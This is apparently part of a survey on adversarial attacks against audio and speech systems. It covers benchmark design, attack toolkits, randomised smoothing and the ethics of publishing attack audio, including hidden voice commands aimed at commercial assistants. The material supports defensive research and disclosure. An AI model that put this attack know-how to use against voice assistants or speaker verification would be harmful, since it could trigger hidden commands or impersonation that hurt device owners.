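Every model is tested with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the last is a black-box search. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, the attacks may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale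 of 0 to 255.

Because four attacks may not be enough, Croce and colleagues give the ranking a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They also publish a warning if the black-box search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so such a drop suggests that the defence is only hiding the gradient.

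They added the warning after testing a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and its black-box search accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running that search from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%, so even AutoAttack, a strong standard test, had overstated the model's robustness by a factor of 2.5.

To be eligible, a model must have usable gradients, use no randomness, and run no search procedure when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Testing such a defence properly requires an attack designed for it.

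Critics say that AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all the images it produces at the standard perturbation limit. This is a fair complaint about the size of the perturbations, but the detectors faced no adaptive attack, because AutoAttack is designed to fool only the classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls AutoAttack widely adopted but uses weaker attacks, because AutoAttack reduces almost every ordinary model to below 10% accuracy. That makes it a poor way to rank undefended models, though it isn't meant for that purpose.

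The ranking may be out of date, since the newest item in the news list on Croce and colleagues' package page is from May 2022.

### What makes this harder for audio

Speech Robust Bench is the closest speech equivalent of RobustBench because it computes attacks separately for each recogniser, but it lacks RobustBench's column for outside adaptive attacks. Copying all of RobustBench's design for speech would raise several problems.

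The first is that a transcript can be partly wrong, whereas an image label is either right or wrong. This makes it less obvious which clips to pass on to the next attack. A benchmark of untargeted attacks could run every attack on every clip and keep the highest word error rate, but this would take more computation. For targeted attacks, it would also have to set the target phrases in advance.

Decoding can also make a recogniser seem robust when the attack is merely weak. Attacks compute gradients from the probabilities that the network gives to each character or word piece, but the decoder chooses the final sentence. An attack can therefore reduce its loss considerably without changing the transcript.

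Network design has a similar effect. Olivier and Raj found that projected gradient descent did less damage to encoder-decoder recognisers, which have a second network to write the text, than to the same encoders used alone. They suspect that the deeper models merely made the gradients less useful, since Carlini and Wagner's method still made the Transformer version output every target phrase. A standard audio test would need at least both attacks. It would also be slow, since Olivier and Raj used only 100 clips for the attacks that needed the most computation.

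A single ranking couldn't cover speaker verification, sound classification and refusals by audio language models, because success means something different in each. There is also no obvious audio counterpart to the "8 out of 255" limit on changes to images, since recordings differ so much in loudness.

RobustBench's entry rules would also exclude many of the defences that audio researchers have proposed. Rounding the samples would be excluded because it removes usable gradients, and checking a random portion of the transcript would be excluded because it is randomised.

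### Tools that compute new attacks

Several toolkits let researchers compute attacks on their own models. The most actively maintained appears to be the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a general Python library. IBM announced speech recognition support with version 1.4, which IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes. The Linux Foundation's AI and data arm now hosts the project, according to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*. The Linux Foundation lists three active maintainers who can approve changes and a median response time of 30 days.

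The latest version on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025, but more than a third of recent downloads were of older versions. Version 1.20.0 dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks, along with any attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, so anyone repeating an early audio experiment may need an older release.

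Armory runs attacks and defences under recorded settings, and its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* shows how much those settings affect the results. In a targeted attack on the recogniser DeepSpeech 2, the word error rate against the target phrase fell from 0.63 with a limit of 100 iterations to 0.20 with 200 and 0.11 with 400. The baseline defence in the same evaluation made recognition worse under untargeted projected gradient descent at 20 dB, raising the word error rate from 46% to 53%.

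The robust_speech toolkit, which Olivier and Raj released with their comparison of recognisers, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and extends SpeechBrain, an open-source speech library. SpeakerGuard, a similar toolkit for speaker recognition, came out of the 2022 study *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. Users can't learn from a release paper whether anyone still maintains the code, so they should check the date of the last change and whether anyone answers bug reports before building on Armory, robust_speech or SpeakerGuard.

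Toolkits can also contain weakened versions of strong attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, which can introduce bugs or weaken the attacks unnoticed. Stored files can help reveal this, because if a toolkit's attack needs a much louder perturbation than the stored one for the same clip, phrase and victim, the toolkit's version is probably faulty.

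Even a faultless toolkit only runs standard attacks against the new model, so somebody still has to work out how the defence might fail. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this step, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they tested.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can't change the vote much, because the noise already covers most of the same variations. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, the result can't change under any perturbation whose total size (L2 norm) is below

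R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For p = 0.5 the radius R is zero, and for p = 0.999 it is about 3.1σ.

In the workshop paper *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this on one small neural network, using single words from Speech Commands and everyday sounds from ESC-50. They calculated each guarantee from 10,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error. The last column gives the median radius as a signal-to-noise ratio, so a lower figure means a stronger guarantee.

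| Dataset | Noise level σ | Correct, with some guarantee | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 84 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.1% | 66 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 91 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.5% | 73 dB |

The accuracy is respectable, but the guarantees cover only extremely faint perturbations. Samizade and colleagues' attacks on Speech Commands average about 10 dB, making them about 600 times larger in amplitude than the best median guarantee here. Carlini and Wagner's method produced attacks between 14 and 40 dB in Olivier and Raj's comparison of recognisers. For speech with a typical sample value of 3,000, the 84 dB guarantee doesn't cover the rounding error from saving a 16-bit file.

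This is partly due to the settings. Every median radius in the study is about 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can establish even when they all get the same label, so at least half the clips reached that limit. Ten times as many copies would improve the guarantee by only about 1.5 dB, whereas doubling the noise level improves it by 6 dB. Accuracy on single words hardly fell over the range of noise levels tested, so more noise could probably give a stronger guarantee for that task, but it is unknown how much stronger it could get before accuracy collapses.

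Park and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the energy of the waveforms, which depends only on clip length because they scaled all clips to the same average power. The radius limits the perturbation's total size, and an ESC-50 clip spreads that total over five seconds instead of one, which accounts for the whole 7 dB. By the same calculation, a 15-second sentence would lose nearly 12 dB compared with a one-second word.

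The guarantee also depends on where the system adds the noise. Adding it to a spectrogram instead of the waveform raised the ESC-50 figure from 65.5% to 68.4%, but that guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram, while an attacker changes the sound. Clipping the noisy copies to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the Speech Commands figure from 92.3% to 80.1%. Much of that loss probably occurred because the scaled recordings often went beyond ±1, so the clipping cut into the sound itself. With clipping, the guarantee applies to the classifier and the clipping together.

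Smoothing a speech recogniser is harder, because noisy copies of a long sentence may produce many different transcripts, with none clearly the most common. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* adapts the method to transcripts. Żelasko and colleagues found that smoothing and passing the audio through a vocoder each made two recognisers more resistant to attack. When they attacked one recogniser and the vocoder together, the transcripts still had a high error rate when compared with the target phrase. This experiment is better evidence than a test on stored files, but it does not guarantee robustness.

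A guarantee against added noise also doesn't cover everything an attacker might do. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, notes that smoothing addresses additive perturbations. Speeding up a recording or playing it in an echoing room can change the waveform by far more than the certified radius.

### An order for testing a defence

The cheapest tests should come first, so that researchers spend time on adaptive attacks only when a defence has survived everything else.

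1. **Check the stored files.** Run them on the unprotected model and set aside those that no longer work. Run the original clips too.
2. **Switch on the defence.** Measure how many attacks still work and how much ordinary accuracy falls. Stop here if the defence does badly. Otherwise, save the outputs and repeat the test after every software change.
3. **Compute new attacks on the defended system.** Use at least one gradient-based and one black-box method, and increase the number of steps until the results stop changing.
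4. **Look for signs of a faulty attack.** An attack with no loudness limit should always succeed, and white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones.
5. **State any guarantee separately.** Give the radius as a signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the clips, and any processing that follows the noise.
6. **Attack the defence adaptively.** Give the code and the model to people who didn't build it and have them design attacks for it. Report their success rate, the effort they spent and how much louder the perturbation had to be than on the unprotected model. If knowing the defence barely helped them, suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

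## Risks and safeguards in publishing attack audio

Anyone who downloads attack files to test a voice assistant can also play them to someone else's. Before publishing the files, researchers need to estimate the added risk, which is the harm people could do with them beyond what they could already do with the published paper, the attack code and publicly available models.

A published audio file mostly saves computing time, sometimes hours, for an attacker who can run the attack code. But the publisher chose the phrase and the victim model, so an attacker who wants a different phrase or model still has to run the code. The file is more useful to someone who can't run the code, because playing it takes no skill.

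Anyone close enough to a voice assistant to play it a file can usually just say "open the door". A file's advantage is that bystanders may not notice the command. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested commands hidden in music on five commercial speech recognition services and three voice assistants. In its user study, people took the played files for harmless audio clearly more often than with earlier methods, but only 55.6% of the 200 listeners did so.

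An impostor can't get past speaker verification just by speaking, so ordinary speech is no substitute for an attack file. However, each file in the AdvSV collections imitates one enrolled person, so an attacker would have to find a system that has enrolled that person and uses a similar enough model. To get into a particular customer's bank account, a thief would almost certainly need to compute a new file.

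Some collections let users recover a reusable attack. If an attack uses a universal perturbation, users can extract it from a single pair of original and attacked clips, even if the publisher withholds the code. Users can probably extract Olivier and Raj's wrong-language perturbation this way, because Olivier's Whisper collection includes the original clips. That adds little risk because the code was already public. Similarly, someone could estimate a fixed filter such as Malafide by comparing a clip before and after filtering.

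The release pages for AdvSV, EvilHarmony, the Samizade archives and the Whisper collection report no cases of misuse. This is very weak evidence that nobody has misused the files, because publishers can't see what people do with an open download. If a voice assistant obeys a hidden command, its owner may also think it misheard. With no record of past harm, estimates of the risk have to be based for now on what the files can do.

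### The arguments for restriction and for openness

The argument for restricting access goes roughly like this:

1. Ready-made files let people carry out attacks that they couldn't have prepared themselves.
2. Some of those people would do so.
3. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.
4. Researchers who need the files can ask for them.
5. Publishers should therefore give the files only to people who ask.

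The first premise is true only of files that work on systems people still use. The second is plausible but hard to test, and it is less worrying because an attacker could simply speak the command. The third is a good reason to start cautiously when the risk is unclear, since a publisher can open a restricted collection later but can't take back one that is already public.

The fourth premise is doubtful because researchers change jobs, stop answering requests, and may turn down people they don't know. Restriction also hinders research, even when there are good reasons for it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, withheld its private targets, exploit instructions and patches while disclosure was pending. The researchers acknowledge that this limits others' ability to rerun the study.

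The argument for openness also has several premises:

1. Determined attackers could discover the same weakness on their own.
2. Developers can't protect against a weakness they don't know about.
3. Research groups can compare attacks and defences fairly only if they have the same files.
4. Researchers should therefore publish the files.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) uses the first two premises to defend publishing an attack on a family of language models. The first is reasonable, but it doesn't cover casual attackers, who are most likely to benefit from ready-made files. The second supports publishing the finding but doesn't require publishing the files, because researchers can send examples to the developers privately.

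Only the third premise concerns the files themselves, and the long series of detectors whose scores can't be compared supports it. But it only shows that researchers need access, not that everyone does. The disagreement is therefore about how well access on request works in practice, and whether the added risk of open publication is large enough to justify the inconvenience of requesting access.

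Before publishing their paper, Tramèr and colleagues notified the creators of all thirteen defences they had broken and offered to send them the adversarial examples. The creators of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues accept that someone could use their methods against a deployed system, but they firmly believe that the help to defenders outweighs this risk. The decision to publish was fairly easy because they knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defences, but publishing a file that works on a commercial assistant calls for more care.

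### From obsolete models to attack code

The files in the Zeng collection target an obsolete version of DeepSpeech. Unless a product still uses that version, publishing the files adds almost no risk, and there is little reason to restrict access.

Reporting an attack on Whisper to OpenAI doesn't protect people who run their own copies, because OpenAI can release a better model but can't change copies that have already been downloaded. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a similar dilemma, in which researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing is easier to justify for Whisper, because its users can switch to another model or add a defence, while a patient can't easily replace an implant. Attackers can also download Whisper and compute their own attacks with public code, so the published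 audio files give them little extra help.

Files that work on commercial services add more risk. Attackers can't download the models behind these services, and attacks computed on other recognisers often fail to transfer, so a file already known to work is valuable to them. But the company can change its model at any time, and even a small change may stop the file from working. Telling the company before publication and waiting for an update is therefore more useful than it would be for an open model.

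Replay-tested files also save attackers some work, because they show which attacks survive a loudspeaker and a microphone. An attacker using AdvSV would probably play the same files that Wang and colleagues played, rather than their recordings, but could use the recordings to choose which files to play. The outcome labels that researchers need would make this choice even easier. The added risk from AdvSV is still small, since its attacks target research models and the playback conditions were unusually easy. Replay-tested files that target a commercial assistant would be much more concerning.

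Attack code is more dangerous than a fixed set of files because the user can choose the phrase, the recording and the victim. A trained copy of the AdvSV 2.0 replay simulator, for example, would probably help an attacker more than all the clips in the collection. But standard attack code has been public since 2018, and several toolkits include it. Publishing it again, or publishing files that it can easily produce, adds almost no risk. Researchers have a better reason to withhold code if it makes an attack work on a commercial product for the first time.

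### EvilHarmony

*EvilHarmony* is an attack on commercial speech recognisers that hides commands in ordinary recordings. In one example, the command "what is the weather", aimed at Tencent's recogniser, is hidden in a recording of two people debating. The project page also has files for Alibaba's recogniser and videos of attacks on Google Assistant, the voice input of the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and the voice assistant on a Surface Pro 9 tablet.

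The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies and sent them demonstrations. Google's reward panel classed the report as an abuse-related method with high impact and paid $5,000. Microsoft rated it low severity and passed it to the product team.

Both companies may have been right, because a hidden command can do more on some products than on others, and their reward schemes may use different criteria. Google's decision was also about the method, which can produce new files, so it is only weak evidence that the particular files on the page are dangerous.

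Anyone can download those files, along with the original recordings and synthetic speech in five voices. The researchers don't say how long they waited after reporting the problem or whether any company changed its product, so it is unclear whether the files still worked when they went online. The researchers could have retested the files just before release and held back only those that still worked.

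The files carry everyday commands such as "play music", "turn on the light" and "send a message". Most would be a nuisance at worst, although "open the door" is more serious if the assistant controls a lock. Many of the transcripts are inexact. Alibaba's recogniser transcribed one file as "You can open the door, You call it for living" and another as "To make it a warmer". A person can guess the intended commands, but an assistant might not carry them out.

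### The people in the recordings

An attack on a speech recogniser poses little risk to the person speaking, because listeners still hear the original words. An attack on speaker verification also involves a second person, the enrolled person the model mistakes the speaker for. The AdvSV demonstration page by Wang and colleagues identifies both by their VoxCeleb speaker numbers. Very probably nobody asked these celebrities whether they were willing to appear in a collection of attacks.

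A voice recording becomes biometric data when a system uses it to identify the speaker. Unlike a password, a voice is hard to change after someone has learned to imitate it. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, researchers should protect biometric and medical data more strongly than other data.

For the attacks in AdvSV 2.0, Wang and colleagues switched to audiobook readings from Libri-Light, citing its large number of speakers (about 7,400) and its compliance with legal requirements. They don't name the requirements or say whether VoxCeleb fails to meet them. The genuine speech in the test set still includes VoxCeleb2 interviews. Even if the audiobook recordings are legal to use, the narrators probably didn't expect their voices to be used to test attacks on voice security.

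A source corpus can also have rules that its licence does not mention. TidyVoice2026 Challenge's *TidyVoiceX_ASV* (2025) contains Common Voice recordings from about 5,000 speakers and has a CC0 licence, which waives nearly all copyright restrictions. Yet its page says that Mozilla's usage rules forbid using the data to identify speakers. The page for a companion collection, TidyVoice2026 Challenge's *TidyVoiceX2_ASV Dataset*, allows only speaker verification and says that the original Common Voice rules apply.

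Checking whether a volunteer is the person they claim to be is different from working out who they are. Researchers who use adversarial files made from Common Voice should assume that the ban on identifying speakers still applies, since adding a faint perturbation doesn't make the voice anonymous. Samizade and colleagues describe Common Voice as a Creative Commons corpus, which fits the CC0 licence better than the software licence on Olivier's card.

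Publishers also need a way to remove the data of a speaker who withdraws consent. For AdvSV 2.0, Wang and colleagues would have to delete every file made from that speaker's impostor clip and every attack that imitates them. They would need a list linking each attack to the speaker it was made from and the speaker it imitates, and they couldn't delete copies that others had already downloaded.

### What each safeguard can stop

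Harmless target phrases limit what people can do with the stored files. Whisper only transcribes "OK Google, browse to evil.com", but the phrase would be a poor choice for a file that works on a voice assistant, which might act on it. A sentence about the weather last Tuesday could test the recogniser just as well if it were about as long and as hard to produce. People can still use the code to make files with other phrases, and the safeguard doesn't apply to untargeted attacks, which have no target phrase.

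Telling the vendor helps only if the vendor can act on the problem and considers it serious enough to do so. For commercial services, researchers should follow the system owner's procedure for reporting security flaws under the NeurIPS code. For an open model, it would make sense to tell the companies that use it as well as the one that released it, but researchers may not know which companies use it.

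**Delaying publication** gives the vendor time to respond. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 security conference lets researchers ask to keep an accepted paper private until the conference opens on 11 August. Papers from the first round normally go online after the 14 January deadline for final versions, so this could give a vendor almost seven more months. But if nobody intends to fix the problem, waiting only postpones the risk and holds up other researchers.

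Requiring users to request access puts off casual users and gives the publisher a list of people to contact if a file turns out to be faulty or a speaker withdraws. It won't stop someone who lies on the form, or an approved user who passes the files on.

Licence terms mainly affect people who intend to obey them, such as companies. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks detectors of Android malware, released its code under a licence that forbids unethical or harmful uses, but this is unlikely to deter a criminal who is already trying to spread malware. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* says that its data and code are for defensive research, but releases them under CC BY 4.0 and the MIT licence. Both allow other uses, so the restriction is probably not binding.

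**Withholding the code** is most effective when the method is new and hard to reproduce. It also makes it harder for others to check the results or design adaptive attacks, and it doesn't necessarily show that the researchers were careful. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on using language models to carry out cyberattacks, half of which had released their source code or prompts. In each half, only four of the 27 papers reported a specific countermeasure, such as disclosing a vulnerability, controlling access or giving defenders advice about language models. Of the papers that released material, 19 acknowledged that attackers could use the work, compared with 12 of those that didn't.

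Dataset cards help honest users avoid mistakes. A card can record which model the files attack, whether they still worked at release, and which uses the source corpus's terms forbid, but users can ignore it.

Checksums and version numbers protect dataset users more than potential victims. Users can check whether a file has been altered by comparing checksums, and version numbers identify which release a study used. If a publisher removes a speaker or a dangerous file, users can see from the new version number that they should replace their copies, but nobody can make them do it.

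### What the publishers did

| Collection | Who can get the audio | Stated licence | Attack code or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samizade and colleagues | Anyone | "Creative Commons", type not given | Release page has only the detector code |
| Olivier, Whisper collection | Anyone | CC BY 4.0 | Public |
| Wang and colleagues, AdvSV | People who fill in a form | CC BY-SA 4.0 in the revised paper | Project page links to a description of how they built it |
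| ASVspoof 5 | Anyone | In a file to read before downloading | Attack protocols available by email |
| *EvilHarmony* | Anyone | Not stated on the project page | None on the project page |

Riskier audio doesn't always have stricter access rules. Wang and colleagues review requests for AdvSV, which contains attacks on research models, while anyone can download files that the EvilHarmony researchers tested on commercial products. The review may still be justified because AdvSV contains biometric data. Unusually, ASVspoof 5 makes its audio public but restricts the instructions for making more, which is sensible if the instructions pose the greater risk.

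Wang and colleagues give the AdvSV licence as CC BY in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they give it as CC BY-SA 4.0 in the abstract and conclusion, but still as "CC-BY" in the introduction, with a link to the BY-SA licence. The intended licence is therefore probably CC BY-SA 4.0, although users should check the terms that come with the files.

Both licences allow commercial use and require credit. Under BY-SA, anyone who publishes an adapted version must release it under the same or a compatible licence. Both also allow redistribution, so the first person to receive AdvSV could legally put it online for everyone, at least as far as Wang and colleagues' own rights are concerned. The form controls only who gets the files directly from them. Their licence can't grant rights that belong to the owners of the original interviews.

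### Conference and host rules

Conferences want researchers to publish their data, but their rules differ in how much they allow researchers to withhold attacks. Under the earlier policy in USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, researchers had to share their data and code publicly and permanently, or the conference would reject the paper even after accepting it.

USENIX's rules for 2027 still expect researchers to make their material public once a paper is accepted, but allow exceptions for licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied. Researchers must explain any omission and, if possible, should still give the material to the reviewers, who must keep it confidential. This suits attack audio well, because someone outside the research group can check that the files work before the group decides not to publish them.

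USENIX has also relaxed its ethics requirements. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says that every paper submitted for 2026 needed an analysis of the people the research might help or harm. The guidelines, quoted in Li's university lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2* (2026), also asked how publication itself might affect those people, now and in the future. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, though it can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The 2027 IEEE S&P security conference strongly encourages researchers to share their material.

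NeurIPS (2026) has stricter rules on access in its evaluations and datasets track. Researchers can restrict access to a dataset only if this is necessary for the public good, for example because it contains sensitive medical data. The application process must be open to a large section of the public, give a quick answer and remain available for many years. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if the researchers misuse this exception. The AdvSV form might be quick enough, but the other conditions would be hard to meet with a form that one research group reviews.

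Under the NeurIPS call for papers, reviewers must also be able to get the data without a personal request to the lead researcher. If the data aren't public by the deadline for the final paper, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings. Researchers can keep a separate private test set, but the public part has to be the main contribution. A group could use this option to publish attacks on open models and withhold those that still work on commercial products.

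Since 2026, researchers who submit a dataset to the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track must also describe its limitations, possible biases and intended use in a standard machine-readable file. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, say reviewers will see a warning if this information is missing. The file's fields for sensitive personal information and maintenance plans would be good places to record the source corpus's rules and how a speaker can withdraw.

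These procedures depend heavily on researchers recognising the risks in their own work. NeurIPS holds a separate ethics review mainly when the ordinary reviewers raise a concern, and those reviewers alone decide which papers to accept. *Frame the adversary* (2026), a paper about an attack method, answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards for risky data and models, on the grounds that the paper "does not pose any such risks". That may be correct if the paper releases nothing dangerous, but the one-line answer gives reviewers very little to assess.

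NeurIPS recommends hosting datasets on Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face or OpenML, and leaves researchers to check each site's terms of service. Size shouldn't be a problem, because the smallest limit among the four sites is 200 GB per dataset, and AdvSV 2.0, with about 800 hours of audio, would take up roughly 92 GB at 16,000 16-bit samples a second. Format can be a problem on Hugging Face, which automatically produces the required description only for certain file types. Its page for Olivier's collection recommends replacing the loading script with a format the site can read directly.
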